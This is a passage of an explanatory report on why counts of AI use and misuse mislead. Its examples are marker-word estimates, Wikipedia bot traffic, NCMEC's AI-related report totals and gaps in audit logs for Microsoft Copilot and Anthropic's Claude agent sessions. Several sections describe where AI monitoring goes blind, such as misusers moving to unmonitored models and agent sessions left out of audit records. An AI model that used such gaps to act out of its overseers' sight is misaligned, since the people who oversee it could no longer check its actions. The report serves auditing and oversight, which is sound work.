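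Avoidance weakens the lower bound but doesn't make it false. In the example, the bound falls from 2.7 percent to 0.6 percent, and "at least 0.6 percent" is still true when the real share is 30 percent. A fall in the bound therefore doesn't show that the real share has fallen.

Copying is more dangerous for the method, because it can push the bound above the real share. If people pick up words that LLMs use often, they will use those words more in papers they write without help, and the true $p_{\text{human}}$ will be higher than the projection from before ChatGPT. Suppose people writing unaided now used the word "these" in 40 percent of abstracts rather than the projected 33. The observed 50 percent would then support a bound of only 17 percent, instead of 25. Kosch and colleagues cite some evidence of copying. Yakura and colleagues found that the marker words became more common in unscripted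 speech on academic podcasts after ChatGPT's release.

When people copy AI's vocabulary in their own writing, it distorts estimates based on large sets of words more than estimates based on one word. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words. In 2025, 95 percent of full papers contained at least one of them, and the resulting estimate of AI use was 68 percent. These figures imply that they expected about 84 percent of papers to contain one of the words if nobody had used AI. If copying had raised that figure to 88 percent, the estimate would drop to 58 percent, and at 90 percent it would drop to 50 percent. A fair amount of copying would therefore change the exact percentage without overturning the claim that most papers show signs of AI help.

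Holzwarth and colleagues tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. But their simulated humans used each word equally often before and after LLMs arrived, so the test couldn't reveal an error from copying or avoidance. The researchers acknowledge both effects and expect them to be smaller and slower than the effect of AI editing itself. Surveys give some independent support. In one by the publisher Wiley in mid-2025, more than 70 percent of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing. But surveys also depend on the people being measured, who may not admit to using AI.

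Differences between groups are also hard to interpret. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated AI use in 2025 at 37 percent in mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent elsewhere. People writing in a second language have more reason to use an LLM, so much of this gap may be real. But Kobak and colleagues had already pointed out in their preprint that native speakers may be better at noticing and removing an LLM's unnatural words, in which case part of the gap reflects editing skill rather than AI use.

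Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, picked 15 words that writers did not seem to have learned to avoid, including "crucial", "valuable" and "these". Gray took this approach because Dimensions, the database of full papers used in the study, records only the year of publication, which made it impossible to exclude papers from after the lists became famous. One of the 15 words, "pivotal", looks like a mistake, because Geng and Trotta had reported it among the words whose use was falling. Including it probably made the estimate slightly too low.

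Gray then cautiously projected each group of words forward at its fastest yearly growth from before 2023. Papers with at least two of the eight strongest markers still exceeded the projection by about 730,000, or 12 percent of all papers from 2024. As a control, Gray also counted "red", "blue" and "yellow", and found almost no excess. This control helps rule out a change on the provider's side, because the colour counts would also have risen if Dimensions had started to hold more full texts. It does not guard against writers avoiding "crucial", which they could learn to do from Gray's list.

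Words that LLMs underuse may last longer as markers. Geng and Trotta found that "is" and "are" kept declining in abstracts. Gray notes that a writer can easily delete "delve", but that it's harder to put missing words back naturally. A vendor could still change how often a model uses these words as easily as it could for any others.

### Moving to a channel nobody watches

Because marker words are in the finished paper, they can reveal AI use whichever model the writer chose and wherever it ran. A vendor's logs cover only its own service. Gray points out that ChatGPT and similar tools are notionally blocked in China, yet papers from China show some of the highest rates of AI use. Holzwarth and colleagues put the 2025 rate at 82 percent for China and 39 percent for the United States. Comparing the two countries by counting ChatGPT accounts would miss most of this, because writers in China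 may use other companies' models or reach ChatGPT while hiding their location.

An AI company that counts misuse on its own service can't distinguish people who have stopped from people who have moved to a channel it doesn't monitor. Suppose 50 careless and 50 careful misusers each have one session a month on a company's service. The monitor flags every careless session and 60 percent of the careful ones, so it makes 80 true flags and has a recall of 0.8. The company then announces stricter enforcement, and all the careful misusers switch to an open-weight model on their own computers. True flags fall to 50 and recall rises to 1, because only the easy cases are left. To the company, misuse would seem to have fallen and the monitor to have improved, although there is as much misuse as before and half of it now happens where the company can't observe it.

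More testing on the company's own sessions would not correct this mistake. The company needs a measure that doesn't depend on the channel, such as the one marker words provide for scientific papers. For some kinds of misuse, such as fraudulent emails, investigators could look for the results wherever they appear, but misuse that leaves no visible result can't be measured this way.

### Bots that Wikipedia counted as readers

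In the spring of 2025, Wikipedia seemed to gain a great many readers in Brazil. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, publishes counts of page views and tries to separate people from bots. According to its staff's public log, *Investigate rise in May 2025 Reader metrics* (2025), views from Brazil that the foundation's system classed as human reached 1.5 billion in May, up from 275 million a year earlier. Human views across all the foundation's sites appeared to be up by 9 percent. The system also counted about 300 million separate devices in Brazil, more than in the United States and well above Brazil's population of a little over 200 million.

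Staff soon suspected that their filter had missed some automated traffic. Such a mistake can easily distort the count of human views because bots make up so much of the traffic. In slides about the problem, the Wikimedia Foundation put bots' share at 35 percent of page views. If a filter counted a tenth of those views as human, the human total would rise by about 5 percent.

The staff developed a new way to recognise the bots and tried it on data from before and during the surge. It reclassified as bots 3 to 4 percent of the supposedly human traffic on 12 April, an ordinary day, and about 85 percent on 25 May, near the peak. The remaining traffic on 25 May was close to the ordinary level. Even if every view the new filter removed on 12 April came from a real reader, its error rate would be no more than 4 percent, and some of those views were probably from bots.

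They then checked more days for false positives, started using the new filter and began to correct the figures for the preceding months. They could do this only because they still had the detailed logs, which the foundation normally deletes after 90 days. Staff had obtained a temporary extension when they realised they might need to recalculate. They also kept some identifying features of one suspected operator out of the public log. Researchers who study AI writing had published the words they used as markers, and some writers then avoided those words.

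For anyone outside the foundation who uses its page views, the bots' arrival was a subject-side change and the correction was a provider-side change. A researcher who downloaded the figures for May 2025 in June and again after the correction would have two different sets of figures for the same month. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Update regular reporting to reflect break-out of "automated" traffic* records an earlier revision, which created a separate category for suspected bots that don't identify themselves. The foundation publicly documented both this revision and the correction, which Google did not do for its 2022 change to Health Trends. Pew Research Center added its own filter to Wikipedia's, excluding any page with an unusually high or low share of views from mobile devices, which can be a sign of bots.

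In October 2025 the foundation reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8 percent from the same months a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center. Part of that fall may come from the new filter. The foundation keeps its logs for at most 90 days, so it presumably couldn't apply the filter to the 2024 data and compared a stricter count with a looser one. The April test suggests that this difference could account for a few percentage points of the fall, if the traffic in the test was typical.

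But a stricter filter can't explain most of the decline. Average monthly views fell 7 percent, from 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024 to 18.0 billion in the year to June 2025, according to a table from Movement Insights, one of the foundation's teams. The staff planned to correct only the last two months of the second year. Some readers have probably moved elsewhere. A University of Washington paper estimated that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, had reduced search-engine visits to Wikipedia by about 5 percent, as Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the measure. Someone who reads only the AI-written answer adds nothing to Wikipedia's page views, even if the answer came from Wikipedia.

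## When a count depends on what others choose to report

Some of the most quoted figures on AI misuse are totals that one body adds up from many organisations' reports, whereas Wikipedia's page views all come from one organisation's servers. Each contributor decides what to look for, how certain it must be before it reports something, and how to label it. If any one of them changes these choices, the published total can change too.

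If contributor $i$ sends $r_i$ reports in a year, the total is

$$T = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_n.$$

Each $r_i$ comes from that contributor's own monitor, so it depends on the monitor's coverage, recall and false positive rate as well as on prevalence (the amount of misuse that takes place). $T$ therefore measures reporting volume, which can change while prevalence stays the same. Because $T$ is a plain sum, one large contributor can outweigh all the others combined.

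The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit established by Congress, publishes counts of the reports that online companies send to its CyberTipline. American companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find, and in 2024 the REPORT Act extended this duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Platforms sent 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). This twelvefold increase came mostly from more complete reporting. NCMEC credits the law with the increase and thinks the new figure is closer to the truth.

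### Reports marked "Generative AI"

NCMEC began counting reports connected with generative AI in January 2023. As first published, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* listed 4,700 reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Of the 1.5 million, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon uses only for material it finds while preparing data for AI models.

The surge became news in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months. The headline described AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as "flooding the internet". According to Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon and 75,000 from OpenAI, the second-largest source. In a correction a day later, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading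 Data*, the newspaper said that the figure covered attempts to create such material as well as finished images, but this was still wrong for most of the reports.

In September NCMEC released its own half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). AI-related reports rose from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The 2025 figure is 45,000 lower than the newspaper's total for the same six months. NCMEC's post mentioned neither this difference nor Amazon.

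In January 2026, a Bloomberg investigation, which The Star carried as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), revealed what Amazon had been reporting. Amazon was collecting data from outside sources, including the public web, to train its models. Before using the data, it reduced each file to a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the hashes of known abuse images. A match therefore pointed to an old photograph or video of a real victim. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material.

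Many of the reports did not concern abuse material. Amazon had set what the spokesperson called an "over-inclusive threshold", accepting loose matches so as not to miss anything. People at Amazon later reviewed the matches, and Amazon (2026) gave the results in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The reviewers confirmed 4,376 of the 1,098,047 reports from 2025. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, which reduced its company-wide total for the year from 1,120,171 reports to 26,500.

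Amazon's scanner had a very low false positive rate. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon said it scanned "billions of pieces" of content. If that means at least two billion, the scanner wrongly matched no more than about one piece in 1,800, or 0.055 percent. But confirmed abuse material made up at most about two pieces in a million, so only one report in 250 was right. Amazon could have caught this by having people check a few hundred matches before sending the rest.

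### Growth with and without Amazon

Removing Amazon from the 2025 total leaves roughly 400,000 reports. How fast the rest grew depends on whether the 2024 figure also includes Amazon, and that is uncertain. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. Amazon's transparency report for that year already described scanning training data and reporting what it found, so these were probably reports of the same kind. Whether Amazon marked them "Generative AI" in 2024 is not public. The two extreme assumptions give very different histories:

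| How Amazon is treated | Growth from 2023 to 2024 | Growth from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Left in throughout | 14.3-fold | 22.4-fold |
| Removed from 2025; none of its 2024 reports were in the total | 14.3-fold | 6.0-fold |
| Removed from both years; all of its 2024 reports were in the total | 7.7-fold | 11.0-fold |

Under either assumption, AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon rose a great deal. But their growth slowed sharply in 2025 if the total excluded Amazon's earlier reports, and sped up if it included them. A legislator can't tell from these figures whether the problem is accelerating, though a single number from NCMEC would show which row is right.

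NCMEC counted only 6,835 AI-related reports in the first half of 2024, so about 60,000 of that year's 67,000 must have arrived in the second half. Amazon set up its reporting channel sometime in 2024. If it did so around the middle of the year and marked its reports as it did later, its reports would account for about half of that jump. Coffren (2025), NCMEC's chief witness at a December 2025 Senate hearing, nevertheless presented the 1,325 percent rise from 2023 to 2024 as evidence of new forms of exploitation.

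Even without Amazon's reports, the total depends heavily on a few companies. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent 75,000 of the remaining 105,000 reports, or 71 percent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, may have mattered as much later in the year. It sent more than 135,000 reports of all kinds in 2025, and if most of them concerned AI, xAI would account for up to a third of the 400,000. NCMEC's figures by type of AI use don't show which company sent which reports.

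### How far the correction went

Pfefferkorn and Techdirt both concluded from Bloomberg's investigation that companies were reporting very little AI-generated abuse material. Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase. Both relied on a statement to Bloomberg by Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". In context, McNulty was probably talking about material found in training data. Pfefferkorn's same letter cites OpenAI's 75,000 reports in six months, which is not a small volume.

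Two months later NCMEC published a breakdown of the reports that had not come from Amazon:

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Abuse material found in training data | more than 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Users attempting to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to an abuse file, with no text prompt in the report | more than 145,000 |
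| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | more than 133,000 |

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 182,000 reports about offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI abuse material. This is the sum of the second, third and fourth rows. Four-fifths of these reports are in the fourth row, which covers reports that include a file someone gave to an AI tool but no written request. Some of those users surely wanted new images. Others may have asked a chatbot to describe or discuss the file, since NCMEC's wording for this group covers people who "engage or alter" one. The total is strong evidence that large numbers of people give abuse material to AI tools, but much weaker evidence of how often they get new material from them.

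NCMEC has since revised the page. The later version of *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", omits the sentence about Amazon, and raises the number of reports with too little information from 133,000 to 200,000. NCMEC doesn't explain these changes. The first breakdown added up to only about 330,000, some 70,000 fewer than should have remained without Amazon's reports, so the increase may simply come from adding the missing reports to that category.

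The revised series still gives 67,000 for 2024. If that figure includes Amazon's reports, the series now counts the company in 2024 but not in 2025, which makes growth look slower than it was. Readers who compare the page with an older copy will also see that the 2025 total has fallen by nearly three-quarters, with no explanation on the page.

In November 2026, Childlight, a research institute on child safety, used the revised total to calculate that AI-related reports had increased by more than 8,400 percent since 2023. The original total would have given an increase of about 31,800 percent. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) relayed Childlight's warning that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated material, and added that many of the reports do not establish what AI was used for. IBTimes UK's headline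 that day was *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).

### Counting files instead of reports

NCMEC also has a measure that depends less on how companies fill in the form. Its staff review the images and videos it receives and label those they judge to be AI-generated. They labelled more than 158,000 from January 2023 to December 2025. Companies marked just over 11,000 files as AI-generated in the same period, although NCMEC had added an option for this in October 2023.

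If the staff are right, and the 158,000 files include every file the companies marked, the companies identified about 7 percent of the AI-generated files they sent. As a group, they therefore left the AI label off most of those files. They also attached it to more than a million reports that had nothing to do with AI-generated images, so no single correction factor could fix both errors.

The staff's count has the advantage that one organisation applies one definition. Amazon's reports could not have inflated it, because they arrived without the files. But staff can label only what companies submit, so the count would still rise if a large platform began to scan more of its users' uploads. NCMEC also publishes the count as a three-year total, which can't show a trend.

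Analysts at Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identify AI-generated abuse images themselves. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they found 6,310 in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, which is nearly three times as many per month in 2026. This is useful support for a real increase because the IWF's count doesn't depend on how an American company ticks a box. It is not conclusive, since the count still depends on how many analysts are looking and where they look.

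### The form or the companies

Pfefferkorn, who studies online child safety at Stanford, blamed the CyberTipline's form for much of the confusion. The form had one checkbox for "Generative AI". NCMEC's technical documentation defined it as marking a file believed to be AI-generated, but companies also ticked it for known images in training data, written requests with no image, and users who uploaded a known image to a chatbot. Pfefferkorn and colleagues had learned this from interviews, including one with NCMEC in February 2025, so NCMEC knew about the ambiguity months before it released the half-year figures.

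In its reply, NCMEC said it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to allow "more granular and clearer reporting", but argued that no form could make up for what companies choose to leave out. Amazon's reports had not included the file, its hash, or where Amazon had found the match. NCMEC also said that it had learned of the false positives only that month. In Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that reports from this channel would lack the information needed to act on them. The warning Amazon described did not cover the possibility that most of the reports would be wrong, and no rule required Amazon to disclose that.

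Each side is right about a different error. A separate box for material found in training data would probably have prevented the confusion with AI-generated images, even in automated reports, because Amazon would have needed to set it only once. Amazon could also have put the same information in the form's existing free-text field. But a better form would not have exposed the false positives, since Amazon had not yet reviewed its matches and NCMEC had no files to check.

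NCMEC could also have avoided the worst misunderstanding without changing its form. It knew who had sent each report, and it publishes yearly totals by company. If the September table had shown Amazon's reports separately, readers could have seen that one company accounted for most of the rise, even if they didn't know why.

Most of the documented improvements since then are in what companies send. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* lists changes at eight companies up to August 2026, including human review at Amazon before it files a report. Amazon now also supplies web addresses, file names and the files themselves. In January it had said it lacked the data for an actionable report, so it must have been able to recover at least some of that information. Three months after the committee's list, Childlight was still recommending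 separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of the two.

### Better reports will move the count again

These reforms will make the 2026 figures harder to compare with those for 2025. If Amazon finds as much abuse material as before and reports only what its reviewers confirm, its contribution will fall from 1.1 million reports to about 4,400. Other companies planned smaller changes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* describes Discord's plan to combine reports into 12-hour batches to cut duplicates and Roblox's plan to change its reporting threshold. Either change could lower the number of reports without any change in abuse.

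Some fixes can instead raise the number of reports. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*, xAI's early reports contained so little about users that NCMEC found more than 90 percent of them impossible to act on. xAI then resubmitted all its past reports with more detail. Grindr has resubmitted about 7,000 reports and promised about 54,000 more. Each resubmission counts as a new report unless NCMEC matches it to the original, so a company that adds detail to its old reports could appear to have a growing problem.

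xAI's total is ambiguous even without resubmissions. When the committee published the companies' answers in June 2026, xAI had sent over 127,000 reports that year, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. This could reflect more abuse on its service, more users, or better detection. A company that stopped looking would have the best figures of all. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) has asked NCMEC to name AI companies that have not registered to report, which is a question about coverage that the yearly totals can't answer.

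### Databases built from the news

Databases of AI incidents depend on news editors who don't think of themselves as contributors. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the database's editors group articles about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news articles automatically. News editors decide what either database can include, and they choose stories for their readers, not to keep a statistical series consistent.

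One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, groups six articles from 20 and 21 August 2025. Two of them have the same headline, apparently because one website republished another's story. Counting articles would give this flaw six times the weight of an event that one outlet covered. Counting incidents avoids that problem but still leaves out any event that no article covered.

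The effect of a change in press interest depends on how newsworthy an event is. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten outlets decide independently whether to cover each event. If each covers a minor event with probability 0.02, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{10} \approx 0.18.$$

If AI becomes a more popular subject and each outlet's probability of covering a minor incident doubles to 0.04, the chance that the database records the incident rises to about 0.34. The database would then record 83 percent more minor incidents in a year, even if the number that took place stayed the same. For a major event that each outlet covers with probability 0.5, the chance is already 99.9 percent, so extra interest barely raises it. Counts of severe, public incidents are therefore more reliable for tracking trends than counts of all incidents. When editors lose interest in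 a subject, familiar harms drop out of the database even though the harms continue.

The count can also change with how events are classified. The OECD distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. In the Copilot entry, an AI wrote that no specific harm was described but still classed the event as an incident. The explanations for at least three of the six articles treat the harm as having happened. In borderline cases like this, a reporter's wording or a new version of the AI that reads the articles could move events from one category to the other.

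### How public health handles unreliable reporters

Public-health agencies have dealt with changing contributors for much longer. The CDC, which published the official flu figures that Google tried to predict, also runs the National Syndromic Surveillance Program. Emergency departments across the United States send it records of patient visits, usually within a day, and analysts use them to track illnesses and injuries. New hospitals keep joining, and a plain total of visits would rise each time one did. Other hospitals drop out for a while when their software fails, and some send records with the diagnosis missing.

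The CDC's analysts reduce this problem in two ways. They usually report a condition as a share of all visits, so that a new hospital adds to both the numerator and the denominator. For comparisons over time, they also often include only hospitals that reported consistently throughout the period. Many of the CDC's published studies include only hospitals that meet two conditions. The coefficient of variation of a hospital's visit counts (their standard deviation as a percentage of their mean) must be no more than 40. On average, at least 75 percent of its visits each week must also have an informative diagnosis, meaning one that isn't blank or a placeholder such as "unknown".

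Amazon AI Services would have failed both kinds of test. Its reports rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to about 3,000 a day in 2025. Even if the daily number had been perfectly steady within each year, the coefficient of variation over the two years would have been about 95%. It would have failed the test of informative content because NCMEC found usable location information in none of its 1.1 million reports. NCMEC already publishes a list of companies that sent at least 100 reports in a year and left out such information in more than half of them. It could calculate its trends both with and without those companies.

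The first condition would be harder to apply to the CyberTipline. A company whose reports tripled halfway through the period would have a coefficient of variation of 50 and be excluded, even if AI misuse on its service really had tripled. The CDC avoids this problem because it checks the stability of all visits rather than just visits for the illness it is studying. A hospital's flu visits can rise sharply while its total barely changes. The CyberTipline has no equivalent of total visits, because companies send only what they consider suspicious. To build one, NCMEC would need each company to report how many files or conversations it had checked, along with any change in its matching threshold.

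Filters of this kind also miss changes in how a hospital codes diagnoses. The hospital sends as many records as before, with every field filled in, but the same illness now appears under a different code. Analysts can catch this by searching the patient's stated complaint as well as the diagnosis code, since a change in one need not affect the other. They can also plot each hospital separately and look for a sudden step on a single date, a method that would have made Amazon's reports stand out long before anyone knew what they contained.

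## Missing records that look like good news

In a silent loss, records of some activity never reach the monitor, so no alert fires, and whoever reads the results takes the lack of alerts as a sign of safety. People eventually asked why Amazon's reports to the CyberTipline had passed a million, but they rarely ask why alerts have gone down, because fewer alerts is the result they wanted.

A system can omit records by default without warning its users. Microsoft 365 keeps a central audit log of what a company's staff do, and security teams can search part of it in a table called OfficeActivity. According to SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), the table covers roughly 40 percent of the logged activity by default, "but nothing in the data signals that the rest is missing". Records from Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, are missing altogether if the customer isn't subscribed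 to a particular feed. A search for misuse of Copilot would then find nothing, whether or not there had been any.

### Low coverage and low recall

A monitor can miss misuse because it never had the record (low coverage) or because it had the record and didn't flag it (low recall). Take the earlier invented example of a million sessions, of which 100 are misuse, with a false positive rate of 0.001. Starting from a coverage of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8, halving either one leaves the same number of true flags:

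| | Recall halved | Coverage halved |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Recall | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| True flags | 36 | 36 |
| False flags | 900 | 450 |
| Missed misuse sessions with a record | 54 | 9 |
| Misuse sessions with no record | 10 | 55 |

When recall is low, an analyst can write a better rule and run it over the stored logs to find some of the 54 missed sessions. This helps much less when coverage is low, since even a perfect rule would find only nine more sessions because the other 55 left no records to search.

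Missing records make activity look safer than it was when the losses are concentrated where misuse is most likely. Records lost at random would still leave a fair sample, but losses in real systems tend to follow a boundary in the software, such as one product or one sign-in method, so there is rarely good reason to assume they are random.

### Microsoft's lost security logs

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents stopped uploading logs. (These agents are small programs that collect records, not AI systems.) According to a Microsoft review quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft fails to collect critical security logs, exposing customers to risks*, a fix for a bug in the log collection service had exposed an unrelated bug in the agents. The affected agents went into a deadlock, a state in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely.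 They kept collecting records in a local cache but couldn't upload them. If a cache filled up before the system restarted, new records overwrote the oldest ones, which couldn't be recovered.

Customers' services kept running, so their users had no reason to notice. Mitiga's *How Missing Logs Impact Cloud Security* (2024) lists the gaps that Microsoft reported:

| Product | What was incomplete | Dates in 2024 |
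|---|---|---|
| Entra | Sign-in and activity logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Sentinel | Security alerts | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Monitor | Diagnostic logs | 5 September to 3 October |
| Azure Healthcare APIs | Diagnostic logs | 7 to 20 September |
| Azure Logic Apps | Platform logs | 8 to 20 September |
| Azure Trusted Signing | Signing logs | 8 to 27 September |
| Power Platform | Reports (minor discrepancies) | 9 to 19 September |
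| Azure Virtual Desktop | Application logs | 14 to 29 September |

Many customers rely on Sentinel to raise alerts, and some of its alerts were missing. A security team that judged September by the number of alerts could have concluded that the month was quiet.

The loss probably wasn't random even within a single product. A busy machine fills its cache sooner than an idle one, so the busiest machines would have lost records first.

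Microsoft detected the fault on 5 September, the day the earliest gaps in the table begin. By 19 September it had a workaround, restarting the agents or their servers. cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), an entry in a catalogue of Microsoft's notices, gives 3 October as the creation date of the Microsoft 365 Message Center notice, four weeks after detection. These dates suggest that Microsoft took longer to tell customers about the fault than to detect it, though a consultant quoted by CSO Online criticised how long detection took. Microsoft also used Azure Service Health, so some customers may have heard earlier.

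John Sheehan, a Microsoft vice president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had fixed the problem by rolling back a service change and had communicated with every affected customer. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers who had lost data but had not been notified. Both accounts could be true, because only a Global Administrator or a designated privacy reader could open the Message Center notice. According to Techzine's *Microsoft bug crippled security logs*, Beaumont said that many security teams don't have that access.

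The published dates could also mislead customers. Business Insider, which broke the story, reported that logs were missing from 2 to 19 September, so a team that relied on those dates would have wrongly treated the next two weeks of sign-in logs as complete. Mitiga advised customers not to assume they were unaffected just because Microsoft hadn't contacted them, and to check whether the volume of logs they received had changed.

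One of the gaps was in records from Trusted Signing, which companies use to certify that software comes from them, and it led Microsoft to bill customers too little. A customer could have found this gap without being notified by comparing the bill with its own count of signed programs, but few security logs can be checked this way.

### Copilot's incomplete audit records

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a company's files to answer questions, and the audit log is supposed to record which files it read and for whom. Until August 2025, some records omitted files whose contents Copilot had used. An investigator checking who had seen a confidential document would have found no trace of those reads.

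Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found the gap on 4 July while testing a product that depended on the log, and reported it to Microsoft the same day. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes what followed. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's case tracker still showed staff trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and Korman could publish from the 18th. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft said it had no plans to disclose the problem.

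Korman had asked for a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft first replied that it assigns CVEs when customers need to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. It then added that it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical". Microsoft had said in its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) that it would publish CVEs for critical cloud flaws even when customers had nothing to do. Korman agreed that the decision followed Microsoft's policy but thought the policy was wrong.

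Korman's argument is stronger. Fixing a flaw in a log protects only future records, so the customer may still have work to do, whereas an automatic fix for most other flaws leaves the customer with nothing to do. A hospital or bank that had relied on the log to show who opened a file might need to reopen an old investigation, and it could do so only if it knew the log was unreliable. Pistachio also learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the same problem a year earlier, so the gap may have lasted at least that long.

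Nobody has published an estimate of how many reads were affected. Korman thought the gap could arise by chance and that most customers' logs were probably wrong, but a customer can't work out from that what share of reads its logs recorded.

The repair could also mislead people. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes a test after the fix in which the record listed the files Copilot had used. If the gap had been common, a company counting sensitive files read through Copilot would have seen the count rise that August. Without notice of the fix, it might have blamed its staff for the increase.

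A related product had a similar problem within weeks. Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build their own AI agents, and Microsoft documented which administrative changes to those agents it would log. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that researchers made some of these changes and found that four kinds left no record, including changes to an agent's authentication and to its own logging. A security team would especially want to know about those changes.

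Datadog reported the gap on 2 September 2025 and confirmed on 15 October that all four events were being logged. In November two of them were missing again. By March 2026 they were still appearing only intermittently, and Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the fault. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft said it was logging as intended and changed the documentation to match.

### Claude's agent sessions

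Anthropic told customers about a much larger gap from the start. In March 2026, its *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) warned that activity in Cowork did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API. Anthropic told organisations that needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

But Cowork was on by default. The alternative source of records, the OpenTelemetry export that Elastic uses, sends nothing until an administrator sets it up, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. A company that left both settings alone would have had agents at work and no central record of what they did. If it already used the Compliance API to review chats, it would have kept receiving them. The missing sessions were riskier than the chats because Claude could read files and run code in them.

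Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* dates the new way of retrieving sessions from users' machines to 11 August 2026. Anthropic launched coverage of Cowork and Claude Code as a beta. By November, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* no longer labelled coverage of either product as beta, though it used the label for newer ones, such as the Claude add-ins for Microsoft 365.

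The coverage is still partial. Anthropic currently lists these exclusions:

- Claude Code sessions that run through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, the services through which those companies sell access to AI models
- Claude Code sessions in which the user signs in with a developer key instead of a company account
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud instead of on the user's machine
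- sessions on users' machines under a zero data retention agreement, which prevents Anthropic from storing the content
- sessions on users' machines in every product other than Cowork and Claude Code, for organisations with Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law

These exclusions depend on how a session reaches Claude, and the same engineer can use several routes in a day. If a team moves Claude Code from company accounts to Amazon Bedrock to simplify billing, its sessions no longer appear in the Compliance API, even though the work continues.

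In a course for administrators, Anthropic warns that sessions on users' machines are recorded only while the Compliance API is on, and that nobody can fill the gaps afterwards. A company that turns the API on after an incident can't use it to review what happened.

Customers can also lose records because of how they collect them. A typical program checks periodically for sessions that have been active since its last check. Anthropic's system takes a few minutes to index new activity, so a program that requests everything since the exact time of its last check can permanently miss a session whose final activity was not yet indexed at that check. Anthropic's documentation warns of this and tells customers to make the time ranges of successive checks overlap, then remove duplicates.

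A filter can cause a similar loss. Customers can request the records of named users for sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud, but the results leave out sessions that belong to an agent, such as scheduled tasks. An auditor who checks staff one by one would miss the work most likely to have run unsupervised.

Even in a direct search for one session, the reply "not found" can mean that the session never existed, that it belongs to an organisation the customer's key can't read, that it was under zero data retention, or that its records have expired. An investigator who knows only the session's identifier can't tell which of these applies.

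### What AI developers can't see

AI developers also lack some records, because some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR) agreements, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the older form of this arrangement, in which Anthropic stores neither after returning the answer.

The developer still has some information about these customers. Automated classifiers can check each request as it passes through, and Anthropic keeps their results even under ZDR. It can also keep content when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. But it normally lacks the stored text that would let it connect one request with another.

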